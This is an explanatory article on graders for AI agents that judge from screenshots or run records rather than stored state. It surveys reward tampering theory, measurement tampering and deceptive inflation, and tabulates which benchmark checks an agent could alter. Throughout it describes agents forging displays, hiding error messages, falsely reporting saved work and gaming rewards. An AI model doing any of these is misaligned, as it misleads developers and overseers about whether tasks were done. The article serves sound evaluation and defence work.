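# Graders that read an agent's observations instead of the state of the world

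## What a grader can read: the state, the screen and the agent's own record

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, for example by clicking through a website, editing files on a computer or moving a robot's arm. When it stops, a grader decides whether it succeeded. The grader can be a short program, an AI model or a person. Developers use the grader's verdicts to compare agents. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a number called a reward, the verdict is often the reward.

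Many graders never check the relevant state of the world directly. They infer it from a camera image, a screenshot, the text of a web page or a log of the agent's steps, mostly for practical reasons. A screenshot works for almost any application, whereas a program that inspects stored data needs access to the machine, and someone usually has to write it for each task. The inference is reliable as long as the evidence matches the actual state, but an agent can make them differ by accident, by habit or, in training, because it is rewarded for doing so.

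### State, observation and record

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning. The state, *s*, is the condition of the environment at a given moment, including the positions of objects, the contents of files and the rows of a database, whether or not anything displays them. An observation, *o*, is what a sensor or interface shows of the state at that moment. This is written *o* = *O*(*s*), where *O* stands for the camera, screen or other source of the observation. *O* nearly always loses information. A screen shows the front window but not the contents of the disk, and a camera shows only the near side of a box.

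The agent receives an observation and acts, the state changes, and a new observation arrives. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking agents that operate computers, represents a run as a sequence of observations and actions, from a first observation to a last one, *o*<sub>T</sub>. The environment ends in a final state, *s*<sub>T</sub>. The record of the run is the stored sequence plus any reasoning and claims the agent wrote along the way. Other papers call this record a trajectory, a transcript or a trace. It doesn't include the final state, which stays in the machine and is lost when the machine is reset.

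Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses a flight booking to distinguish an agent's transcript from the outcome. The agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the environment's database contains a reservation. Benchmarks differ in whether their success checks read the transcript or the outcome.

### The note that never reached the disk

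Suppose a user asks an agent to open a note, change a meeting time from 3 pm to 4 pm and save the note. The agent opens the note in an editor, types the new time and presses the save shortcut. The save fails because the folder is read-only, and the editor displays no warning. The window now shows 4 pm, but the file on disk still contains 3 pm. The agent then reports that it has updated and saved the note.

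A grader that reads the state opens the file, finds 3 pm and correctly marks the run as a failure. This check is state-grounded, meaning its verdict depends on stored data, such as a file or a simulator's variable, and not on how that data is displayed.

A grader that reads the observation gets the last screenshot, finds 4 pm in the window and marks the task a success. A vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) used this way is a screenshot judge. In practice, such a judge usually also receives the agent's actions and text, which makes it similar to a grader that reads the whole record.

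The grader with the whole record has the most material but does no better here. It finds the old text, the edit, the keystrokes for saving, the new text and a closing message consistent with all of these. It marks a success, perhaps with more confidence than the grader of the single screenshot, although nothing in the record came from the disk. The record does carry some information about the file, because if the agent had forgotten to save, the keystrokes would be missing and a careful grader could have noticed. But the keystrokes are only evidence of an attempt to save, which isn't enough to establish that the file changed.

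Designers of recent graders have turned this into explicit rules. *VeriCUA* (Sun and colleagues) classes the agent's completion message as "asserted" evidence, which can point the grader to something worth inspecting but can never establish on its own that the agent met a requirement. A file read or a screenshot from after the action counts as "attested". *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides evidence into "record" and "world", and record evidence can neither confirm nor refute a claim about what the agent left behind. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets a comparison of the stored state before and after the run overrule the agent's messages wherever both bear on a requirement, on the ground that messages are the easiest evidence to fake. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) calls the kind of mismatch in the note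 case a "trace-state discrepancy" and lists it among the kinds of evidence its grader can cite.

The agent's record sometimes shows things that the final state doesn't. If the user had added "ask me before you overwrite anything", the file would look the same whether or not the agent asked, and only the record would show whether it did. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a refund that a customer must confirm beforehand. The final state can also mislead a grader that doesn't compare it with the starting state. If the note already read 4 pm before the run, a check of the final file alone would credit an agent that did nothing.

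### Blind spots, misreadings and alterations

In the note case, the screenshot judge can't see whether the note was saved. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> be the state in which the save worked and *s*<sub>2</sub> the state in which it failed. In this editor the two produce the same screen, so *O*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) = *O*(*s*<sub>2</sub>), and a grader that receives only the screen has to treat them alike. If it passes that screen with probability *p*, it wrongly passes the unsaved note with probability *p* and wrongly fails the saved one with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1 for any *p*, and a more capable model can't lower that sum. The grader needs more evidence, such as the file itself or a screenshot taken after someone closes and reopens the note. If no further evidence is available, it should withhold a verdict on that point. Zhang and colleagues instruct their system to declare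 such a requirement unchecked instead of inventing a criterion for it.

Suppose the editor now shows a small dot beside the file name while a note has unsaved changes. The screenshot contains the dot, but the judge overlooks it or doesn't connect it with saving. This is a misreading, because the evidence is present and unaltered and the grader draws the wrong conclusion from it. A stronger model, an enlarged image or an instruction to look for the dot can fix this. Programs can misread too, as when a script that searches the file for the exact characters "4 pm" rejects a note that says "16:00".

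In an alteration, the agent changes what the grader reads without completing the task. It might edit the page so that a label reads "All changes saved", or fill the screen with a picture of the editor showing the file as saved. The grader needs a source that the agent cannot write to, because more screenshots would show the same forgery and better vision would not detect a good one.

Typing "4 pm" into the window also changed the screen and left the file alone, but it doesn't count as an alteration under the definition of tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021). The paper writes the observation as *o* = *O*(*s*; θ), where *s* is the state and θ describes how the facts that matter for the task translate into what the grader receives. Some variation in θ is harmless, as when a robot turns its head and the camera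 shows another part of the room. Tampering means pushing θ outside the range that the designer intended. An editor normally shows the text in the computer's memory, saved or not, so typing left the relation between state and observation intact, and the judge's problem was a blind spot. The forged label breaks that relation. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes much the same fault as "measurement tampering", with the emphasis on an AI system that subverts several measurements at once so that they all agree.

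The agent's closing message is awkward to classify, but it belongs with alteration because the agent composes it freely. A grader that accepts "I saved the note" as proof is relying on something the agent can write without saving anything. The verdict is the same whether the false message came from an error or from something more like deceit. If a screenshot in the same record contradicts the message and the grader accepts the message anyway, the grader has also misread the record.

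All three faults can lead to the same wrong verdict, a pass for an unsaved note, so counting errors won't separate them. A practical test is to give a careful person exactly the material the grader had. If the person gets the answer right, the grader misread the material. Otherwise, someone needs to check whether the display was behaving normally or the agent had interfered with it.

### What the agent can write to

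A source is agent-writable if the agent can change its contents without doing the task. Some observations are agent-writable and some are not, and the same is true of stored state.

Suppose the editor stores the time of the last save in a small database, and the grader reads that entry. This check is state-grounded, but an agent with access to the database can fill in the entry without changing the note. Roger and colleagues give a small example of the same problem. A list in a Python program holds a diamond, and a print statement reports whether the word "Diamond" occurs in the list's description. Code that removes the diamond can also replace the function that produces descriptions, so that the word still appears. An agent may also be able to tamper with the program that does the checking, as when a grader runs its tests inside a container (a sealed-off software environment) that the agent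 was free to modify.

Conversely, suppose the grader copies the note's file to a clean computer, opens it there and takes a screenshot. The screenshot is an observation, but the agent has no access to that computer. Unless the agent hides something in the file that disrupts the editor, it can make 4 pm appear in the screenshot only by getting 4 pm into the file.

Even the file needs some care as a source, because the agent must be able to write to it to do the task. That permission is harmless while the file's content is the goal. An agent that puts "4 pm" into the note from a command line, without using the editor, has done what the user wanted. The permission becomes a problem when the file is evidence of something else, because an agent can write "all tests passed" as easily as it can write a note, whether or not any tests passed. For any source, it therefore matters who could change it,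 how, and how soon before the grader read it.

A grader can share the agent's observation or have a sensor of its own. If they share a screen, an agent that covers the editor with a forged picture can no longer see the editor, which it needs in order to work. Everitt and colleagues use a causal diagram to show that this need partly restrains tampering, and that a separate sensor for the grader removes the restraint and leaves a stronger net incentive to tamper. But the agent no longer needs to see anything after its last action, and many graders take their reading then. A separate sensor can still be the better choice, since it may show facts that the agent's view omits and may be out of the agent's reach, but it is worse than a shared one if the agent can reach it.

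### Measuring a grader's errors

Researchers measure a grader by comparing its verdicts with reference labels from human annotators or a benchmark's official checking program. They commonly report four metrics.

- The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the grader marks as successes.
- Precision is the share of the runs marked as successes that really succeeded.
- Recall is the share of the real successes that the grader marks as such.
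- Cohen's kappa is agreement with the labels beyond what chance would produce.

To compute kappa, let *A* be the share of runs on which verdict and label agree, and let *v* and *l* be the shares of verdicts and labels that are passes. Verdict and label would agree by chance on a share *C* = *vl* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *l*) of the runs. Kappa is (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

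The figures can differ sharply. Suppose a grader passes 90% of real successes and 20% of failures, and it judges 100 runs by a fairly good agent and 100 by a poor one.

| | 40 real successes in 100 runs | 10 real successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successes passed | 36 | 9 |
| Failures passed | 12 | 18 |
| Plain agreement | 84% | 81% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
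| Precision | 75% | 33% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.40 |

The grader is equally good in both columns, but two of every three passes it gives the poor agent are wrong. The plain agreement rate barely reflects this. A grader that marked every run of the poor agent as a failure would agree with 90% of the labels but have a kappa of 0.

For the faults described above, the false positive rate is usually the first figure to check. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) explains that a grader with a low rate almost never credits a run that a human annotator would mark as a failure. Some graders may abstain, and Sun and colleagues count *VeriCUA*'s abstentions as failures, which can lower recall but cannot add false positives. Every figure also depends on the reference labels, so a correct verdict counts as an error when the label is wrong.

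### Scoring an agent and training one

When a grader is used only to score an agent, its errors distort the reported pass rate, but the distortion can often be corrected. The reported pass rate equals recall times the true success rate, plus the false positive rate times the true failure rate. In the table, a true success rate of 40% is reported as 48%, and a true 10% as 27%. Anyone who has estimated recall and the false positive rate on a sample of similar runs can calculate the true success rate from the reported one. Comparisons between agents are riskier, because one agent may leave notes unsaved far more often than another, or write more persuasive closing messages.

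During training, the grader's verdicts shape the behaviour they judge. If a screenshot of the new text earns the full reward, a run that skips the save earns as much as one that saves, in fewer steps, so the reward gives the agent no reason to save. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend, without achieving the goal. The agent does not have to alter anything for this to happen, because a blind spot or a regular misreading by the grader is enough. Zhang and colleagues describe the same danger for systems that improve themselves in repeated rounds, where the loop comes to optimise for a flaw in the grader. Because training reinforces whatever the grader passes, the failures that remain may be mostly ones it cannot detect, so a false positive rate of 20% measured on runs from before training is a poor guide to the runs that come after it.

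The relative harm of the two kinds of error also changes when a developer uses a grader to pick out successful runs as training examples. Low recall loses some good examples, but every false positive trains the agent on a failed run as if it had succeeded. In *VeriCUA*, Sun and colleagues accept losing some good examples to keep unsupported labels out of the training data. Their grader abstains when it can inspect the machine and the evidence still doesn't settle whether the task succeeded.

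## Theory: when a reward computed from observations favours changing them

When an agent's reward comes from a grader that reads only observations, the agent can raise its reward by doing the task or by changing the observations. The reward favours whichever method scores higher on average. Theorists were writing about this choice by 2011, at first for idealised agents with unlimited computing power.

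### The delusion box

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that a reinforcement learning agent will alter its surroundings to obtain reward, whether or not it achieves what its designers wanted. Dewey also described an "observation-utility maximiser", which receives no reward signal and instead applies a fixed utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, to the whole history of its observations and actions.

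In the same year, Ring and Orseau asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* what several idealised agents would do with a "delusion box", a device that rewrites their inputs. The world produces an observation, the box applies a function *d* to it, and the agent receives the result. At the start, *d* changes nothing, but the agent can reprogram it as part of any action.

A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be the agent's estimate of the probability that its world contains such a box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), which assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2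 − *r*), if not earlier. This threshold is 0.67 when *r* is 0.5 and 0.91 when *r* is 0.9, so a higher *r* delays the switch, but only an *r* of 1 prevents it.

Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for an agent whose goal is defined over its observations, since the box can produce the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge mostly avoids using the box, because it learns nothing from output it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results without fully proving them, and they assume the agent has already explored enough to be nearly certain about the box.

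The goal-seeking agent is the one most like an agent with a screenshot judge, because its utility depends only on observations. Dewey's utility function also depends on the agent's actions, so it could in principle give a low score to any history in which the agent programmed the box.

### How a causal influence diagram works

The delusion-box argument compares two expected rewards. An analyst can use a causal influence diagram to answer, without any numbers, the narrower question of whether changing a particular thing could raise the agent's reward at all.

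The theory starts with a causal diagram, in which each variable is a node and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a farm with a lawn sprinkler. Arrows run from the rain and the sprinkler to the slipperiness of the pavement, because both make it slippery. No arrow runs from the pavement to the rain, because wetting the pavement does not cause rain, although wet pavement is good evidence of it.

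An influence diagram adds an agent. A square node stands for one of the agent's decisions, a diamond for its reward and a circle for anything else. Dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

An agent can have a reason to influence a variable *X* as a means to reward only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision to *X* and on to the reward. Without the first part of the path, the agent cannot affect *X*, and without the second, *X* makes no difference to the reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proved that, for diagrams with a single decision, no test based on the arrows alone can be more precise than checking for this path. There is no incentive if the path is missing, and if it is present, at least one set of numerical relationships that fits the diagram produces an incentive.

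In one example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the system may earn more reward by shifting those opinions. If the designers instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the influence along an arrow can be zero in a particular case. The test also can't rank two incentives by strength, and its result depends on whether the analyst drew the right arrows.

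### Fake diamonds on the camera

Everitt and colleagues apply the method to a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds and is meant to bring the diamonds to a goal area. The agent and its reward function share a camera that covers four tiles next to the agent, and the reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area.

The grid also has two special tiles, one that adds a fake diamond to the camera's view on each visit and one that adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped over part of the lens, which stay in place as the agent moves. Adding a fifth fake clears them all. The agent collects the most reward by visiting the diamond tile until fakes fill the view and then walking to the goal area, without needing to move the real diamond.

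Two paths in the diagram matter. *A*<sub>1</sub> is the agent's first action, *S*<sub>2</sub> is the resulting positions of the objects, *O*<sub>2</sub> is the camera image, and *R*<sub>2</sub> is the reward. As before, θ<sub>2</sub> represents how positions translate into an image.

- Doing the task: *A*<sub>1</sub> → *S*<sub>2</sub> → *O*<sub>2</sub> → *R*<sub>2</sub>
- Taping over the lens: *A*<sub>1</sub> → θ<sub>2</sub> → *O*<sub>2</sub> → *R*<sub>2</sub>

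The two paths share their last arrow, so removing it would also remove the reward for honest work. The designer's remaining options are to remove the arrow from the action to θ<sub>2</sub>, by putting the camera out of the agent's reach, or to compute the reward from a different input. A state-grounded check does the second, computing *R*<sub>2</sub> directly from *S*<sub>2</sub>. But if the agent can change the stored fact that the check uses, there is again a node like θ<sub>2</sub> between the state and the check.

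### Rewards computed from histories and beliefs

Everitt and colleagues look for remedies that would work however capable the agent becomes, which they don't expect of physical isolation or encryption. One remedy, close to Dewey's idea, is a reward function that receives the full history of actions and observations, so it can withhold reward from any run that visits the special tiles. In the grid, it could reward only one step up, then steps to the right, then a stop. This works whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, but a designer who can specify that way of acting has little need for a learning agent.

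*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes the more practical remedy. The agent learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then computes utility from the model. Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their actual condition and not about his view of it, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about them. In the simplest case, where utility depends on one yes-or-no fact, the agent adds up the utility of each answer, weighted by the probability of that answer under its model.

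In the version by Everitt and colleagues, the reward function receives the agent's belief state, a summary of its history that the agent uses to make predictions. If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera lens, its history includes that action. A good model will therefore predict that the "diamond" moves with the camera and that the goal area is still empty, so the reward stays low.

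This inserts a belief node between *O*<sub>2</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>, but the path through θ<sub>2</sub> remains because the beliefs still depend on the camera. A further arrow, from the action to the belief, protects against the fake picture by letting the agent's model discount what the agent did to the lens. The diagram does rule out an incentive to corrupt the model itself, provided the agent plans with its present model and ignores later updates to it. If the agent takes those updates into account, it may have an incentive to stop anyone from changing the model.

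The remedy rests on several conditions.

- The reward function must read the beliefs correctly. Two models can store the same belief differently, so that (0.9, 0.1) in one means what (0.1, 0.9) means in the other. A reward function that misreads beliefs gives the agent a reason to enter the beliefs it misreads.
- The history must sometimes reveal whether the task is done. The grid meets this condition because the camera starts clean and the agent can clear it again. If nothing the agent can observe ever shows whether a note reached the disk, its beliefs won't contain the answer either. This is a blind spot, and a belief-based reward inherits it.
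- The designer must be able to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard concedes that the specification may match nothing in the model the agent ends up with.

Hibbard supports the remedy with two worked examples but no general proof. His short summary, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that the model must be accurate, but notes that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. (Wireheading is named after rats that neglected food to stimulate their own brains through a wire.) *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalises the contrast. A utility function that depends only on the inner state, the part of the world behind any delusion, gives no incentive for self-delusion, but one equal to the reward signal is maximised by a delusion that fixes the signal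 at 1. The paper also warns that an agent still learning what to value may wirehead indirectly, by shifting the evidence towards values that are easier to satisfy.

Few graders can read an agent's beliefs. The nearest practical equivalent is the record of the agent's actions, which may include the command that altered the page even when the final screenshot looks correct.

### Gaming, tampering and several measurements at once

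Whether the taped picture counts as tampering depends on how the analyst defines *S*. In the diagram above, *S* holds only the positions of the rocks and diamonds, so the picture changes θ and counts as tampering. An analyst could instead let *S* be the complete physical state, including the lens and everything on it. Then the picture doesn't change how the camera works, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Under this definition, the agent has found a state where the reward is too high, which is ordinary gaming of a badly chosen reward. The tomato-watering world, a grid where stepping on a bucket makes every plant look watered, can also be described either way.

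Everitt and colleagues accept this and treat input tampering as one kind of gaming. The agent earns the same reward whichever label is used. The label matters mainly for the repair it suggests, which is to fix the camera if the act is called tampering and the reward formula if it is called gaming.

Roger and colleagues similarly classify measurement tampering as a type of specification gaming, a term close in meaning to reward hacking. When every measurement of an outcome is positive, they call the case a "real positive" if the outcome occurred and a "fake positive" if it did not. Their everyday example is a coding model that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests, and forces the tests to pass instead of writing a correct program. They built datasets for detecting such cases.

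Several measurements protect well against independent errors. If three graders each independently pass 15% of failed runs, all three pass a failed run only about 0.3% of the time. Tampering removes this independence, because an agent that replaces the page all three graders read needs to succeed only once.

### Evaluators who see part of the state

The same problem arises when the grader is a person. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of runs, a model learns to predict which they prefer, and the agent trains on that model's scores. The standard mathematics assumes these people see everything relevant. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed the case where they see only part of it in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

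In this model, the evaluator sees the observations from each run, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. With enough comparisons, training favours the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) whose runs look best to the evaluator.

The main result follows from a short piece of bookkeeping. Let *J* be the average true value of a policy's runs and *J*<sub>obs</sub> the average value that evaluators would assign after seeing the observations. Let *E*<sup>+</sup> be the average amount by which they overestimate runs and *E*<sup>−</sup> the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

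*J*<sub>obs</sub> = *J* + *E*<sup>+</sup> − *E*<sup>−</sup>.

Suppose training produces a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is worse. Its *J*<sub>obs</sub> is higher and its *J* is lower, so its *E*<sup>+</sup> − *E*<sup>−</sup> must be larger. Evaluators must therefore overestimate the agent more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to reduce the underestimation. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that training has fully optimised the policy.

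In the paper's example of inflation, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads a log, and the agent can add a command that discards error messages. An evaluator who finds no message about a package can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the agent never attempted it. If the evaluator usually assumes there was no attempt, a run with a hidden failure scores higher than a run with a visible one, and the agent learns to hide errors. In a simulation where the evaluator considered the two explanations equally likely, standard training produced the agent that hides errors. Overjustification appears when the evaluator is too quick to assume that a missing message means a hidden failure. The agent then prints a long log that nobody wants, to prove that it did the work.

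Modelling the evaluator's limited view helps only partly. Lang and colleagues repeated training in four simulated cases with an algorithm that knew exactly what the evaluator believed. The algorithm found the best policy in three cases, one of them by luck, but failed in the hidden-error case just described. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback can determine how much the evaluator would dislike the suppression.

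The theorem doesn't require the agent to intend anything or to alter a display. Lang and colleagues treat the discarded messages as part of the state and keep the relation between state and observation fixed. They don't cover an agent that tells the evaluator how things went. The discrepancy disappears in the unrealistic case of an ideally rational evaluator who knows the agent's policy and how its environment works, because that evaluator expects hidden errors and gives a clean log less credit.

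### How many runs need a check of the file

Among other remedies, Lang and colleagues suggest mixing evaluations that use full observation with ones that use partial observation, which take fewer resources. An invented example shows how large the share of full-observation evaluations may have to be.

An agent that edits notes succeeds in 40% of its honest attempts. A grader that reads the screen passes every success and 15% of failures, so an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.49. The agent could instead skip the edit and alter the display. The grader passes the altered display 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.70, so training on this reward favours altering the display.

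Now the designer grades a fraction *a* of the runs from the file, and the agent can't tell which. Honest effort earns 0.49(1 − *a*) + 0.40*a*, or 0.49 − 0.09*a*. Alteration earns 0.70(1 − *a*), because the file still holds the old text. Honest effort earns a higher expected reward once 0.61*a* exceeds 0.21, so the designer has to grade more than about 34% of runs from the file.

That figure depends on every number in the example. Each row below changes one of them.

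| Change to the example | Share of runs that needs a file check |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| The file check rejects a quarter of real successes | 41% |
| Alteration also fools the file check 20% of the time | 51% |
| The screen grader accepts every altered display | 56% |
| Honest effort succeeds only 10% of the time | 82% |

Hard tasks need the most checking because honest effort has a low expected reward on them. If altering the observations fools the file check as often as honest effort passes it (40% of the time here), even checking every run does not give honest effort a higher expected reward than alteration.

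Hiding which runs are graded from the file matters even more than the numbers. An agent that can recognise those runs, perhaps from a delay or an extra process on the machine, can work honestly on them and alter the display on the others. It then earns more than an honest agent at any *a* below 1. The file verdicts must also count as reward, because they don't change what training favours if the designer only records them for later study.

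The example also assumes that the agent chooses between honest effort and alteration before it starts. Suppose instead that it tries honestly, notices when it has failed, and alters the display only then. Its expected reward from the screen grader alone would be 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82. A failed run graded from the file earns nothing whether or not the agent altered the display. A failed run graded from the screen earns 0.70 on average with alteration and 0.15 without it, so altering after a failure raises the expected reward at every *a* below 1.

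To deter this, the designer needs a penalty for the alteration itself. If every file check also detects any alteration and subtracts *c* for it, honesty after a failure earns a higher expected reward than alteration once *c* × *a* exceeds 0.55(1 − *a*). With checks on a third of runs, *c* must be more than 1.1, slightly above the reward for a success. With checks on a tenth, it must be nearly 5. A penalty for every bad file would not work, because it would apply equally to honest failures.

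### Whether a trained agent finds the alteration

All these calculations treat the agent as if it compared the average rewards of options it already knows. Training instead makes a behaviour more frequent after the agent has tried it and been rewarded, so it cannot reinforce an alteration that the agent never tries, however high the reward would have been. If an untrained agent alters the display in one run out of 10,000, a training programme of 2,000 runs has only an 18% chance of including at least one alteration.

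Ring and Orseau set this difficulty aside by assuming that the agent has explored enough. Everitt and colleagues expect the incentives they describe to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them, but they don't specify how capable that is. They allow that it may not require advanced causal reasoning, so an agent could come to rely on an alteration without understanding why it works. An agent built on a language model also doesn't begin with random actions. How often it tries an alteration at first depends on what it learned earlier, how the task is worded and which tools it has. Researchers can estimate that rate only by running such agents and counting.

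## Inspection of benchmarks: what their success checks read

The screen grader and the file check in the example above each use only one kind of evidence. Real benchmarks mix the two kinds, often from one task to the next, because designers usually write a separate check for each task and use whatever evidence they can reach. One check may query a database while another in the same benchmark looks for a label on the screen. Whether an agent could alter the evidence therefore depends on the task as well as the benchmark.

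### Games and simulated robots

A game's score usually exists both as a number in memory and as digits on the screen. The Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013 to test agents on Atari 2600 games, has a short piece of code for each game that reads the score from the emulated console's 128 bytes of memory. The reward is the change in that score.

OpenAI Universe (2016) connected agents to ordinary programs through a remote desktop. For many of its Flash games, a text-recognition model read the score from the displayed frame, so a badly drawn digit could produce a wrong reward. VideoGameBench (2025), which tests vision-language models on games from the 1990s, measures progress by matching displayed frames against images of checkpoints taken from walkthrough videos. In both cases the agent has only the game's own controls, so it can do little to alter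 the displayed frames except play the game.

Simulated robotics resembles the Atari case. In the lifting task of robosuite, a set of robot-arm simulations, the check reads a cube's height from the physics engine and passes the run if the cube is more than 4 cm above the table. The check doesn't use camera images, even when the robot does. A physical robot has no such variable, so its graders often have to use cameras.

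*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) points out that real apps and websites offer no explicit reward signal, so someone has to construct one.

### The benchmarks compared

The table covers the games, the robot simulator and the main tests of agents that use software. MiniWoB++ consists of small artificial web pages. WebArena, WorkArena, AssistantBench and WebVoyager test agents on larger websites, while OSWorld uses a desktop computer and AndroidWorld uses a phone. Gaia2 gives the agent simulated phone apps that it operates by calling functions instead of tapping a screen.

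| Benchmark | What the check reads | When | Could the agent change it without doing the task? | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade Learning Environment | Score in the console's memory | During play | No, it has only the joystick | State |
| OpenAI Universe (Flash games) | Score digits in the frame | During play | Hardly, it has only the game's controls | Observation |
| VideoGameBench | Frames matched to checkpoint images | During play | Hardly, it has only the game's controls | Observation |
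| robosuite (lifting) | Height of the cube in the simulator | During the run | No, it has only the arm | State |
| MiniWoB++ | The page's HTML and script variables | End of the task | Only if it can run scripts in the page | State of the page |
| WebArena | Answer, final address, page elements, some stored data | After the run | Answer and address, yes; an open page, sometimes | Mixed |
| WebArena Verified | Recorded network traffic | After the run | It can send requests but not edit the recording | Record kept by the test system |
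| WorkArena | Records in a business application | After the run | Only through the application | State |
| AssistantBench | Answer text | After the run | Yes, but it must match a reference answer | Agent's answer |
| WebVoyager | Screenshots and answer, judged by a model | After the run | Answer, yes; screenshots, through the browser | Observation and answer |
| Replicas of LinkedIn and four other sites | Database and audit log | After the run | Only through the site | State |
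| OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified | Files, cookies, cloud data, interface elements, web pages | After the run, sometimes after the grader saves files | Often, because it controls the desktop | Mostly state |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Stored site data and files, with a model for some items | After the run | Often, through files or a site's hidden functions | Mostly state |
| AndroidWorld | Files, databases and settings; interface elements for some tasks | After the run | Mostly only through the apps | Mostly state |
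| Gaia2 | Log of the actions that change data | After each turn or at the end | Not the log, but it writes the text of its messages | Record kept by the environment |

A benchmark can check different tasks in different ways, which a single label hides. Published descriptions of WebArena's checks differ, and each fits some of its tasks. Rawles and colleagues list the method as matching URLs and text. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds programs that inspect the page, and *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) adds database queries and requests to the sites' APIs.

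Descriptions of AndroidWorld vary in the same way. *MAPLE* (2026) describes the benchmark's rewards as coming directly from the system state, while *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) also mentions validation of interface elements. A reader who relied on *MAPLE* alone would not learn that AndroidWorld grades some tasks from the screen.

### AndroidWorld: a note in storage and a timer on the screen

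AndroidWorld has 116 task templates across 20 apps on an emulated phone. One template, close to the note example, asks the agent to edit a named note in Markor, a note-taking app.

1. Before the run, setup code resets the phone's clock, writes the note with known starting text and adds other notes as distractors.
2. The agent receives screenshots and a list of the interface elements, and it edits the note by tapping and typing.
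3. After the run, the grader reads the file through the Android Debug Bridge, a connection for developers that gives access to the phone's files, databases and settings.
4. The run passes if a file with the right name contains the expected text.

The grader doesn't check Markor's window, so an edit that wasn't saved to storage fails even if it appeared on screen. The agent has no general command line on the phone, so it can change the file only through an app, and a correct change made through any app completes the task.

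Other checks work the same way. For a task that sends a text message, the setup code first empties the phone's message database, so an old message cannot count as a new one. The grader then searches the database for a message with the right number and wording. Each check contributes half the reward for a combined task, such as writing a note and texting it to someone.

The timer task, by contrast, asks the agent to create a timer for a given number of hours, minutes and seconds without starting it, and the check looks for that time among the elements on the screen. Rawles and colleagues use such checks where inspecting the stored state is impractical. The grader can therefore find the timer only if the agent leaves it on display. The agent's own observations also include the list of elements, so here the agent and the grader share a source.

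Rawles and colleagues prefer to grade from stored state for three reasons. The verdicts are accurate, because the grader can inspect an app's data through the same mechanisms that the app uses. The checks keep working after superficial changes to the interface. One check can also serve many apps, since a test for whether a file exists works for notes, drawings and recordings. Relying on stored state limits which apps they can include, so they chose apps that need no login and keep their data on the phone, and they fixed the version of each one.

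### WebArena: the answer, the address and the page

WebArena runs its own copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for sharing code. *WebChoreArena* (2025) extends WebArena with longer chores and uses the same three types of check.

For a question, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference. Depending on the task, the answer must match the reference exactly, contain a given phrase, or be judged by a language model to have the same meaning. Although the agent writes the answer, this check is stronger than accepting "I saved the note", because the agent must give a particular fact. A lucky guess can still pass, as can a long answer that happens to include the required phrase.

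For a task that ends on a particular page, the grader compares the browser's final address with the expected one. An agent can type that address directly, which is harmless if the task was only to reach the page. But if the address is supposed to show that the agent placed an order, the agent could pass without placing one.

The third type of check, used for tasks that change something, inspects the page. Suppose the agent has to set a product's price to $20 in the shop's administration pages. It opens the form, types 20 and is supposed to press Save. The grader then finds the price field by its position in the page's code and compares the field's contents with the expected value.

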